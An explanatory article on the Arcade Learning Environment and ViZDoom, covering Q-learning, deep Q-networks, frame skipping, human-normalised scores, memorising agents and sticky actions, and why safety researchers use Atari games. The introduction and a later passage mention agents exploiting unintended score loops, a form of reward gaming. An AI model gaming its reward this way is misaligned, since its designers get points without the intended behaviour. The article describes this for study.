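# The Arcade Learning Environment and ViZDoom: what they measure and how safety researchers use them

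## What the two platforms are and how an agent learns in them

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) and ViZDoom are free software platforms on which computer programs learn to play old video games. The ALE dates from 2012 and runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. ViZDoom followed in 2016 and runs Doom, a first-person shooter from 1993. Researchers built both for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a numerical reward that marks its successes and failures. AI safety researchers later adopted the same games because they make some failures of trained programs easy to see. For example, a program may collect points by a trick nobody intended, or play badly when the game changes slightly.

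The ALE is a layer of software around Stella, an open-source program that imitates the Atari hardware. A player program sends a joystick movement or a button press, Stella advances the game, and the ALE returns the new screen image and a reward, typically the change in the score since the previous frame (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The ALE also detects when the game has ended. The joystick has nine positions and one button, which makes 18 possible actions.

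ViZDoom does the same for Doom. In *ViZDoom*, Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) wrapped a modernised version of the original engine so that a program can read the screen image and send button presses. Atari games come with a score, whereas in ViZDoom the researcher can write the reward, map and rules for a custom task, called a scenario. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, now maintains both platforms. According to its *Release Notes* (2026), the February 2026 version of ViZDoom added the original Doom levels as ready-made tasks.

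The ALE and ViZDoom provide environments. An agent is a separate program that observes an environment, acts in it and may learn from the results. When a paper reports that an agent scored 20 at Pong, the ALE ran the game and kept score, while somebody's learning algorithm chose the moves.

### A few seconds of Pong

Pong is a table tennis game with two paddles and a square ball. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page documents the ALE's version, in which the agent controls the right paddle and the game's code controls the left. The agent can move up, move down or stay put, each with or without pressing the button, which makes six actions.

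Suppose an agent is playing Pong in the ALE and the ball has just left the left paddle, which belongs to its opponent. The agent receives the screen image and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it observes; in the general case, a policy gives each available action a probability. The ALE returns the next image and a reward of 0, since nobody has scored. The agent keeps choosing actions, 15 times a second, for three seconds, until its shot gets past the left paddle and it receives a reward of +1. If the ball had passed the agent's own paddle, the reward would have been −1. Play continues until one side has 21 points. An episode is the whole game, from reset to end.

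Some episodes don't start on their own. Breakout stays frozen until the player presses the fire button, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, so an agent that never presses it stays in an episode that never ends.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In Pong this is simply the agent's points minus its opponent's, somewhere between −21 and 21. Most agents, however, train on a discounted return, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1:

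return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a point earned on the 45th choice is worth 0.99⁴⁴, or about 0.64, at the first choice. Researchers train agents on the discounted sum but report the undiscounted score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note that agents generally reach higher scores when they train on the discounted sum, which rewards earlier scoring.

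The example is hard to learn from because 44 of the 45 rewards are zero. Some of the 45 choices won the point and others made no difference, but the reward doesn't indicate which. In other games, thousands of steps can separate an action from its consequence.

### From a table of values to a deep Q-network

Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with the delay by learning values for actions. The value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the discounted return that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Once the estimates are good, the policy is trivial: take the action with the highest value. The agent begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

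Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The target uses one more step of real experience than the old estimate. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. If moving up has a value of 0.50, the reward is 0, the best next action has a value of 0.60 and α is 0.1, then the target is 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594 and the estimate rises to 0.5094.

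Repeating this small correction over many rallies gradually updates the values of earlier actions. The first point the agent wins changes only the value of the last action before it. The next time the agent reaches that situation, the action that led there gains value too, and eventually the estimates at the start of a rally reflect how it ends. The agent must also try actions that look bad, or it will never find out that an estimate is wrong. A common method is to act at random some fraction of the time and take the highest-valued action otherwise.

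In its simplest form, the algorithm keeps its estimates in a table with an entry for every pair of situation and action. A table is impractical for Atari games. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) notes that a typical game has millions of distinct states. A table treats each state as unrelated to the rest, so what the agent learns about a ball near the top of the screen doesn't help when the ball is one pixel lower.

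The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a convolutional neural network, a kind of network that applies the same small filters all over an image, so that a pattern it can detect in one place it can detect anywhere. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it at the AI company DeepMind. Their network takes in a shrunken greyscale picture of the screen, 84 pixels on a side, and has one output for each action, so a single pass gives the values of all of them. Learning now means changing the network's weights θ instead of a table entry:

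θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max q̃(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ] ∇q(s, a)

The term in brackets is the same error as in the table version. The last factor, the gradient, gives the direction to shift each weight to raise the network's estimate for the action just taken. All situations share the same weights, so one correction also changes the estimates for many other screens. This lets the network generalise, but it can also make training unstable, because each correction changes the targets of later ones.

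Two methods keep this under control. The first is to compute the targets with a second, frozen copy of the network, written q̃. Hausknecht and Stone explain that the 2015 version of DQN refreshes this copy only every 10,000 updates. The second is experience replay, in which the agent stores its recent steps, up to a million of them in the 2013 work, and learns from random samples of that store. Random sampling helps because consecutive frames are nearly identical and make poor training data. It also helps because the agent's current behavior skews its new experience. If the current best action is to move left, new experience comes mostly from the left of the screen and distorts what the network learns next. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a plain-language account of the DeepMind work, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report that switching replay off caused a severe drop in performance.

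In the 2013 Pong experiments, random play averaged −20.4, an expert human averaged −3, and DQN averaged 20, one point short of a perfect score. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design for seven games and, apart from one setting in Space Invaders, the same training settings. So that these settings would work across games, they clipped rewards during training, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This makes no difference in Pong, but in a game with large and small rewards the agent cannot tell them apart. The learning method was the same for every game, but they trained a new network from scratch each time, so an agent that had mastered Pong had learned nothing about Breakout.

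Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it turned out better than expected and less probable when it turned out worse. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, for example 20%, in any one round of updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on 49 Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

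### Skipped frames, stacked frames and what the screen hides

The Atari produces 60 frames a second, and an agent seldom needs to decide that often. With frame skip, the agent chooses an action and the platform repeats it for a fixed number of frames. The ALE usually repeats it for four, which is why the agent in the Pong example makes 15 choices a second. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games in the same time. The length of the skip can interfere with a game. In Space Invaders the lasers blink, and with a skip of four they were invisible in every frame the agent received, so Mnih and colleagues used a skip of three for that game.

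Kempka and colleagues measured the effect of skipping frames in a simple ViZDoom scenario in which the agent moves left and right along a wall and must shoot a single monster on the opposite side. Agents that chose an action on every frame averaged 51.5 points. Those that skipped four frames after each choice did best, at 82.2, while those that skipped 40 averaged only 56.2 because their control was too coarse to aim well. Skipping mainly helped the agent to learn, since the agent trained with four skipped frames still scored 81.3 when it was allowed to choose on every frame. This is probably partly because skipping let the agent play more episodes during training. Each agent had 600,000 learning steps, which covered about 7,000 episodes without skipping and about 105,000 with a skip of four.

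Another difficulty is that a single frame may not show everything the agent needs to choose an action, a condition called partial observability. A frame of Pong shows where the ball is, but not its direction or speed. A ball in mid-screen might be moving toward the agent's paddle or away from it, and the right action differs between the two cases. Partial observability undermines Q-learning, which estimates an action's value from the current observation and so must give that action the same value in two situations that look identical.

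A single Atari frame doesn't show motion, so the standard solution is to stack frames. DQN takes the last four frames it received as a single input. These frames span about a fifth of a second, so the agent can infer a ball's direction and speed from its successive positions. Hausknecht and Stone checked the 49 games used in the 2015 DQN work and found none that remained partially observable with four frames. Outside that set, they gave Blackjack as a counterexample, because the dealer's cards stay hidden however many frames the agent stacks. The ALE did not support Blackjack at the time but has since added it.

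They therefore had to create the problem to study it, and made Flickering Pong, in which each frame has an even chance of being blank. They gave the agent a recurrent network, which carries memory between steps, and fed it one frame at a time. It learned to play well, although no single frame showed motion. A DQN with ten stacked frames could also cope, so the recurrent network had no general advantage while learning. But when agents trained on nine ordinary games were tested on flickering versions, the recurrent agent kept more of its score than the DQN, though both did worse. The problem is more severe in Doom, where a monster behind the player may have been out of view for much longer than four frames.

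### Why safety researchers took up these games

Speed is one reason researchers use these platforms. The ALE runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's speed, and ViZDoom reaches nearly 7,000 on one processor core, compared with Doom's normal 35. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained each agent for 50 million steps. That would take 39 days of continuous play in real time, but an emulator at full speed gets through the frames in about nine hours, not counting the network's computation. Researchers can therefore let an agent fail many times, and no one is harmed when it does.

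Anyone can also watch the agent play, which helps explain its score. In a second ViZDoom scenario, Kempka and colleagues put an agent in a maze with an acid floor, where it had to collect medical kits and avoid poison to stay alive. Its average score rose to about 1,300 out of a possible 2,100. Watching it play suggested why it didn't score higher. The agent often hesitated over which way to go, turning left and right on the spot while losing health to the acid.

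The games are especially useful for safety work because their score is known. Many tasks people would like to give a machine have no reliable score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. One proposal is to let the machine learn the goal from human judgements, but it is hard to measure how well this works on a task like cleaning a table. With an Atari game, the experimenter can hide the score from the agent, have it learn from people who compare short clips of its play, and afterwards check how many points it earned. Christiano and colleagues did this and compared the results with those of agents trained on the real score. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human judges with code that prefers whichever clip earned more points, which let them run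 far more trials.

The game score, which serves as the "true" reward, is an imperfect measure of whether an agent is playing as intended. It records what the game's programmers chose to count, and Machado and colleagues caution that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human player would regard as the point of the game.

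## 2012 to 2015: Atari games as a test of general ability

When the ALE appeared, programs had already beaten the best human players at chess and backgammon, but each program played only one game. The University of Alberta, where the platform originated, says on its project page that agents with broader ability had remained hard to develop, largely because researchers had no agreed way to measure general ability. A win at chess gives little idea of how well the program's methods would work on other tasks.

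Success at a single game can be a misleading sign of general ability, as backgammon had already shown. In the 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon at a superhuman level using reinforcement learning and games against itself. Mnih and colleagues recount that early attempts to do the same for chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and that many researchers came to see the method as a special case. One suggested explanation was that the dice helped the program learn by leading it into positions it would not have explored on its own.

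Bellemare and colleagues therefore proposed testing a method on many tasks that meet three conditions. The tasks should vary enough that success across them is evidence of general ability. Each should be interesting enough to represent problems an agent might face in practice. An independent party should have made them, because researchers who design both a method and its test may unintentionally build a test that suits the method.

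Atari games meet these conditions fairly well. The console has more than 900 titles, including shooters, adventure games and chess. Companies wrote them to entertain paying customers, so they had no reason to favour one learning algorithm over another. The ALE originated in Naddaf's (2010) master's thesis, *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games*, which contrasted testing on Atari games with the usual practice of trying a new method on one or two standard problems. A small improvement at Mountain-Car, a textbook exercise, doesn't imply that the method will be better at flying a helicopter.

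The games vary only so much, since they all have the same kind of screen, joystick and score. Games made for people also draw on what people already know. As Kumaran and Hassabis point out, a person picks up Breakout quickly because they have seen balls bounce off walls, whereas an agent has to work this out from pixels. Comparing the two therefore measures knowledge from outside the game as well as the ability to learn.

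Researchers still make this argument. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes to test machines on a sample of all the games that people could make for one another, and to compare each machine with a typical person who has had the same amount of play. The supply of such games is endless, whereas researchers can gradually fit their methods to the ALE's fixed list.

### The design of the platform

The Atari 2600 is a very limited computer, with a 1.19-megahertz processor, a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and 128 bytes of working memory.

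An agent in the ALE can observe the game through the screen or the memory. The memory gives more complete information. Machado and colleagues note that its contents and the joystick input are enough to infer what the emulator will do next. But the bytes are unlabeled, and one that holds the ball's position in one game may hold the number of lives in another, so an agent that reads memory has to learn what each byte means in every game.

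Stella does not provide a reward signal, so the ALE adds a layer that finds the score and detects the end of the game for each supported title. Every game then has the same interface, and researchers can write an agent once and run it on all of them.

The ALE can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later, so an agent can try an action, see what happens, then go back and try another. A human player cannot do this, and neither can a robot in a kitchen. Bellemare and colleagues included this feature so that the platform could also be used for research on planning, in which an agent works out the consequences of its actions before it acts.

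### Tuning on five games and testing on fifty

Researchers adjust their methods even when someone else made the games. A learning algorithm has settings that people choose, called hyperparameters, such as the step size α and the discount factor γ. If researchers try many settings on a game and report the best result, the score partly reflects their search for settings that suit that game, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would do on a game they had never seen.

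To deal with this, Naddaf designed and tuned his agents on four games (Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then evaluated them without further changes on 50 others chosen at random. Bellemare and colleagues used five games for tuning and 50 for testing. This is like holding some examples back from training in machine learning, except that here the examples are whole games.

The split also needs a rule about what a designer may build into an agent. Naddaf accepted assumptions that hold across a large set of games. Under this rule, a designer may assume that important objects have distinct colours, but not that the player's character is yellow, because its colour varies from game to game.

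Later researchers did not keep to the split. Machado and colleagues found that some chose their settings using the entire suite, and others optimised them separately for each game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced an improved version of DQN, argues that the games differ too much for overfitting by tuning alone to be feasible, but Machado and colleagues see a risk of overfitting in any finite suite, including their own suite of 60 games. In the 2015 paper's own results, adjusting a few settings, such as how often the frozen copy of the network is refreshed, raised the median score across 49 games from 88% to 117% of the human reference. The researchers used the same settings for nearly all the games rather than tuning them for each one, but the higher score alone doesn't show how much of that performance would carry over to new games.

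*Atari-5* (2022) uses a smaller version of the split, recommending three games for developing and tuning an algorithm and five others for reporting results. This takes about a tenth of the compute of a full evaluation.

### The first results

Bellemare and colleagues tested agents that learn and agents that plan. The learning agents used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that was standard before deep networks. It represents each situation by a list of features φ, such as "there is something red in this part of the screen", and estimates an action's value as a weighted sum of them, Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). After every step it makes three calculations:

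δ = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

e ← γλ e + φ(s, a)

θ ← θ + α δ e

The error δ resembles the one in Q-learning, except that a′ is the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. The vector e, the eligibility trace, is a fading record of which features were recently present. When a reward arrives, the update also changes the weights of those features, so earlier actions get credit without many repetitions. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, a feature that was present ten steps ago gets about 32% of the full adjustment.

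How well this works depends on the features, which people designed by hand in 2012. The simplest kind divided the screen into a coarse grid and recorded which colours appeared in each cell. DISCO, short for "detecting instances of classes of objects", first identified the background, then grouped the remaining pixels into blobs, sorted the blobs into classes of similar shape, and tracked each object's position and speed. This is close to how a person would describe a game. Another set of features came straight from the console's memory.

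For each game and each kind of feature, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more with learning switched off. Bellemare and colleagues repeated this 30 times and averaged the results. Testing one kind of feature on 55 games took about nine million episodes, which would have been impractical at the console's normal speed.

The learning agents beat simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of the 55 games. This was evidence of generality, since nobody had adjusted the agents for 50 of those games. But the baselines were weak, and the agents still failed to beat them in 15 games. Some games reward passivity. In Tennis, for example, an agent could avoid losing points by not serving.

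Splitting the games proved useful for judging the DISCO features, which did well on the five tuning games but fell behind on the test games. Results from the tuning games alone would have made DISCO look like one of the better methods. It probably fell behind because its object detection relies on assumptions, such as that the background stays still and objects keep their shape, and its designers developed it while looking at games where such assumptions work.

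Machado and colleagues later observed that counting training in episodes favors agents that improve early. In many games a good player survives longer, so such an agent gets more practice from its 5,000 episodes than one that improves late, and the gap between them widens. Later work mostly counts frames instead of episodes.

The planning agents used the save and restore functions to look ahead, with the emulator as a perfect model of the game, and did no learning. The simpler version tries every sequence of actions to some depth, which soon becomes impossible. With 18 actions, there are 324 sequences of two choices, about 1.9 million of five, and around seven quintillion for one second of play at 15 choices a second. The other version, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), concentrates its limited computation on branches that have gone well, while still occasionally checking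 ones it has hardly tried.

One of these planners had the best score in 49 of the 55 games. The planners had an unfair advantage over the learners because they could look ahead to the exact results of their actions. But their scores show that a program with no special knowledge of each game could do much better than the learners did. The learners' low scores therefore came largely from the difficulty of learning what actions lead to.

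### Measuring an agent against a person

Scores from different games are not comparable. A score of 20 is almost perfect in Pong and negligible in Seaquest. To put games on a common scale, researchers use the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and a chosen human reference at 100%:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Bellemare and colleagues' tables include scores for random play and for a human beginner, so readers can work the formula by hand. In H.E.R.O., a game about rescuing trapped miners, a learning agent scored 6,459, random play 712 and the beginner 6,087. The agent scored 5,747 points more than random play, and the beginner scored 5,375 more. The agent's normalized score is therefore 5,747 / 5,375, or about 107%, which accurately reflects that it played slightly better than the beginner.

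In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent scored 665, random play 108 and the beginner 156. The agent's result is therefore 557 / 48, or about 1,160%. The percentage is this high because the beginner barely outscored random play, which makes the divisor very small. If the beginner had scored ten points more, the agent's result would have dropped to 960%. A year later, Mnih and colleagues recruited an expert who scored 28,010. Measured against that expert, the agent's 665 points come to about 2%.

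The formula fails for Boxing because the beginner did worse than random play. The agent scored 44, random play −1 and the beginner −2. The agent's gain over random play is 45 and the beginner's is −1, so the human-normalised score is −4,500%. Each extra point the agent scores lowers that result by 100 percentage points.

Researchers have kept the formula but replaced the beginner's score with those of stronger players. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalises with fixed scores for random play and a professional player, though its human score for Seaquest is about twice the one DeepMind published in 2015.

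### The deep Q-network on seven games, then 49

The DISCO result suggested that hand-designed features were a weak point, and DQN removed them. According to Mnih and colleagues, earlier methods subtracted the background and treated each of the console's 128 colours as a separate channel. Since many Atari games give each type of object its own colour, this nearly gives the agent the objects' locations. DQN received only the shrunken greyscale image and had to find the objects itself.

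In 2013 Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games for 10 million frames each. It outscored the earlier learning agents on all seven. Their human reference was an expert's median score after about two hours of practice on each game. The last column of this table applies the formula to their published averages.

| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
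| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

DQN beat the expert in three games. Mnih and colleagues also described its play in Beam Rider as close to human performance, a generous description of a 53% score. They said it did poorly in the bottom three games because those games require long-term strategies. The games at the top reward fast, accurate reactions to what is on the screen, which suits a network whose input covers only the last four frames.

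The 2015 version, which DeepMind published in the journal *Nature*, covered 49 games and trained for 200 million frames on each. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it beat the earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of the games. In Breakout it learned, without being programmed to do so, to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball knocks out bricks without further effort from the player.

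DQN's headline result was reaching human level in 29 of the 49 games. "Human level" means a human-normalised score of at least 75%, with a professional games tester as the reference. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints the scores for every game. On those scores, raising the threshold to 100% lowers the count to 23. One of the six games excluded is Ice Hockey, where the tester won by 0.9 goals on average and DQN lost by 1.6. Even a score above 100% doesn't guarantee good play. DQN lost at Tennis on average but scored 143% because the tester lost by more.

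DQN scored below 10% in five games: Asteroids, Frostbite, Gravitar, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero. Results vary so widely across games that the median is 93.5% while the mean is 241%. Boxing alone, at 1,707%, adds about 35 percentage points to the mean because the professional scored only 4.3 points in that game.

The evidence for each game is also weaker than in the first ALE experiments. Bellemare and colleagues trained 30 agents per game, while the DQN scores come from a single training run on each. The 2021 paper gives some idea of how much this matters. It describes a faster version of DQN that ran on a desktop computer, kept almost all the original settings, and reached the 75% threshold in 33 games. Five games moved above the threshold, and Space Invaders dropped below it, from 122% to 65%. Frostbite rose from 6% to 60%. Some of the change may come from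 modifications that let the agent play several copies of a game in parallel, and from reporting the best evaluation during training. The researchers attributed part of it to chance. The broad finding that DQN plays a majority of these games at or near the tester's level held up, but the result for any one game is much less certain.

Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2013 that DQN received no game-specific information and learned from the video, the rewards, the end-of-game signal and the list of possible actions, "just as a human player would". The 2015 version had slightly more information, because during training it treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode, which teaches an agent that dying is bad. Machado and colleagues recommend against this, partly because it relies on knowledge about particular games and partly because other researchers had found that it can lower scores.

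### What "general" meant

In 2015, DeepMind reported running one learning algorithm separately on each of 49 Atari games. As in 2013, each run began with a fresh network, this time with about 1.5 million weights, and produced an agent for a single game. Readers of the headlines might instead have pictured one program that could play all 49. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* describes the aim as having a single algorithm, with fixed settings, learn to play each game separately. Together, the 49 agents played for the equivalent of about five years.

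This is still a meaningful kind of generality. Before DQN, it was unclear whether a neural network could learn from pixels without someone adapting it to each task. Earlier attempts to combine such networks with Q-learning had sometimes failed to produce stable estimates. An algorithm that works unchanged on boxing, driving and submarine games will probably work on some untried tasks too, and a researcher with a new problem can start from it without months of adjustment. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the pressure to use one architecture and one group of settings among the main benefits of the Atari suite.

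But the claim is about the algorithm. It does not support conclusions about how an agent will behave in a game other than the one it trained on, or show that the agent understands its own game in a way that would still hold if the game changed. The tests of 2012 to 2015 could not settle that second question, because researchers tested each agent on the same game it had trained on. The console has no source of randomness, so an agent could in principle earn a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses.

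Training one network to play many games has proved a separate and difficult problem. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains a single model, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games together and compares it with models that each learned one game. The researchers chose this comparison partly because they found no standard baselines for learning the full set of games together through play. The obvious candidate, a multi-game version of the agent UniZero, performed far worse than UniZero did on single games.

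The older meaning of "general" also remains common. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) present Wayfarer, an agent that discovers reusable skills as it plays. Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, it holds the best results on ten of the hardest Atari games. They call it general and domain-agnostic. It learns its skills from its own observations instead of from a designer's goals, and it uses the same settings for all ten games.

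## 2015 to 2018: Memorised action sequences and the change to the test

In the original ALE, almost every game started from the same state each time and responded identically to the same button presses. An agent could score well by finding one good sequence of presses and repeating it, without using the screen. Researchers could not tell from the score alone whether an agent had done this or had learned to react to the game.

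People playing on a real console could not rely on repeating a memorised action sequence. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers commonly generated "random" events from a number sequence whose starting value was fixed in the cartridge. The game advanced through the sequence once per frame, even during the title screen, so the events depended on how long the player waited before starting. River Raid used such numbers to make its enemies less predictable. A program can wait the same number of frames every time and meet the same enemies. Resetting some games could still leave small differences in timers or memory, but according to Machado and colleagues, the ALE contains code that removes them.

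### The Brute

Some of Machado's co-authors wrote an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It stores every episode it has played in a tree. Each point in the tree is a history, the full list of actions and screens since the episode began. Two episodes share a branch until their actions first differ. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute can learn what an action leads to after a given history by trying it once.

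When an episode ends, the Brute works backwards from the last action to the first and updates the value of each:

q̂(h, a) = r + γ max q̂(h′, b)

Here h is the history, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, h′ is the resulting longer history, and the maximum is over the actions b available at h′. This is dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and uses each answer to solve the step before it. The equation looks like the Q-learning target, but it has no step size because a single observation is exact. Actions the agent has never tried count as minus infinity. An untried action might lead to more reward, so q̂ is a lower bound on what the agent could earn.

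Suppose two episodes share their first 200 actions, which earn 100 points, and then split, with one earning 300 more points and the other 450. With γ set to 1, as in the experiments, the two actions at the split have values of 300 and 450. Working backwards, the Brute adds the 100 shared points to the larger value, so the first action of the game gets a value of 550. In the next episode the agent follows the better path from the start.

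To find improvements, it occasionally deviates. After a history it has visited n times, it takes a random action with probability

ε = 0.05 / log(n + 1), up to a maximum of 1

This is about 7% after one visit and 0.7% after a thousand. (The paper's list of settings gives a rate roughly ten times lower, so it is unclear which one the experiments used.) The agent has visited histories near the start of the game most often, so it seldom changes its opening. After a history it has never visited, every action is equally unknown and it plays at random, so one deviation onto a new branch usually leads to random play for the rest of the episode. If the result beats the old record, the new sequence becomes the best path.

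Machado and colleagues ran the Brute for 50 million frames on each of five games and averaged its scores over the last 100 episodes. It beat both learning algorithms they tested in Asterix and Space Invaders, and lost to both in Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it scored 1.1 and DQN scored 32.2. Random joystick movements send the chicken back about as often as forward, so the Brute probably rarely found a crossing to memorise.

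They also cite a stronger result from Bellemare and colleagues, who reported in 2015 that the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. That comparison used a different evaluation protocol, so the two results don't contradict each other. But even two wins out of five are a problem for a test of general ability, because the Brute can't apply what it has learned to situations it hasn't already encountered.

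### Sticky actions

The solution that Machado and colleagues proposed, in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2018, was to make the controls slightly unreliable. With sticky actions, the ALE sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the new one. If the agent chooses action a, the action that the emulator executes on that frame is

- a, with probability 1 − ς
- the action from the previous frame, with probability ς

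The recommended stickiness, ς, is 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* page, this was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

The ALE makes this random choice on every frame, including the frames within a frame skip, until the new action gets through. For a delay of exactly k frames, the old action must repeat k times, each with probability ς, and then the new one must succeed, with probability 1 − ς:

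P(delay of k frames) = ςᵏ (1 − ς)

With ς at 0.25, the new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds. Machado and colleagues print the formula as (1 − ς)ᵏ ς, which appears to swap the two terms. As printed, the formula would mean that only 25% of actions take effect immediately and that the average delay is three frames, which contradicts their definition.

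Even delays this short ruin a memorised sequence. If a sequence contains 20 changes of action, the probability that they all take effect on the intended frame is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A five-minute episode in these experiments has 3,600 choices and could easily include hundreds of changes. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for a late action, for example by holding the joystick a frame longer. For the Brute, a late action tends to produce a screen that has not appeared before at that point in the game, and from there it plays at random. The version in these experiments recorded how often each outcome followed each action, but with so many possible histories, a long one would seldom recur.

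Machado and colleagues repeated the five-game experiment with sticky actions. Besides the Brute and DQN, they tested Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, a newer set of hand-designed features that records the relative positions of coloured blobs.

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), fixed | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
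| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix, and in Seaquest and Space Invaders it fell below the scores that earlier papers reported for random play. DQN lost at most 11% and did slightly better in two games. Sarsa(λ) lost up to 19%, so sticky actions made some games harder even for an algorithm that didn't rely on memorisation, but this effect was small compared with the Brute's losses.

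These agents were trained and tested with sticky actions, so the experiment shows that DQN can learn without a perfectly repeatable game. It doesn't show whether the DQN agents of 2013 and 2015, which trained without sticky actions, had memorised parts of their games. To find that out, someone would have to take agents trained without sticky actions and test them with sticky actions.

### Other ways to add randomness

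Hausknecht and Stone had done this in 2015 with a different kind of agent. They compared two sets of neural networks produced by evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters networks and keeps the best scorers. One set had evolved on games without randomness and was known to memorise. The other had evolved with occasional random actions, which lowered its scores but made it more tolerant of disturbance. A good source of randomness should lower the first set's scores but not the second's.

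Across 61 games, the memorising agents performed much worse even when random actions replaced only one in 200 of their choices. Randomly repeating the previous action reduced their performance as much but had very little effect on the other agents. This method was the forerunner of sticky actions, and the platform added an option for it in June 2015, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*.

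Hausknecht and Stone also tried starting each episode with a random number of no-ops, frames on which the agent does nothing. DQN's 2015 evaluation used a version of this method. No-ops leave the agent in full control once play begins. Waits of up to 499 frames changed the memorising agents' scores in every game except Pitfall, where those agents scored zero anyway, but the waits also considerably lowered the scores of the more tolerant agents.

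Machado and colleagues object that Brute-like methods still do well with random no-op starts. This is compatible with Hausknecht and Stone's finding, because their agents had evolved from a single starting point, whereas an agent that trains with random waits can memorise a separate sequence for each wait length. A maximum wait of 30 frames, a common choice, creates only 31 starting points, and everything after the start is still deterministic.

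With human starts, the researcher records a person playing and begins each of the agent's episodes at a random point in the recording. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but the agent can still memorise what follows each start. Someone also has to pick the starting points, and scores from different ones aren't comparable because, for example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can't win 21 points.

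The remaining methods add randomness throughout the episode. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disrupts memorisation, but it can also cause a mistake the agent could not avoid. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life after one wrong jump. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before landing near an edge, and the previous movement will probably stop in time.

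OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of training environments, varied the frame skip instead, so that each action lasted a random number of frames. This changes only the timing, but it forces every agent to use frame skip and stops it from reacting during the skip. Each action also takes effect immediately, so the agent keeps perfect reaction times.

Sticky actions have drawbacks too. The agent records the action it chose, which is sometimes not the one the emulator executed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that uses these records to learn how to represent the screen. It still beat the human baseline with sticky actions, but did worse than without them, and the researchers suspect the mislabelled actions were the cause. In *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow,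 which combines DQN with several later improvements, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

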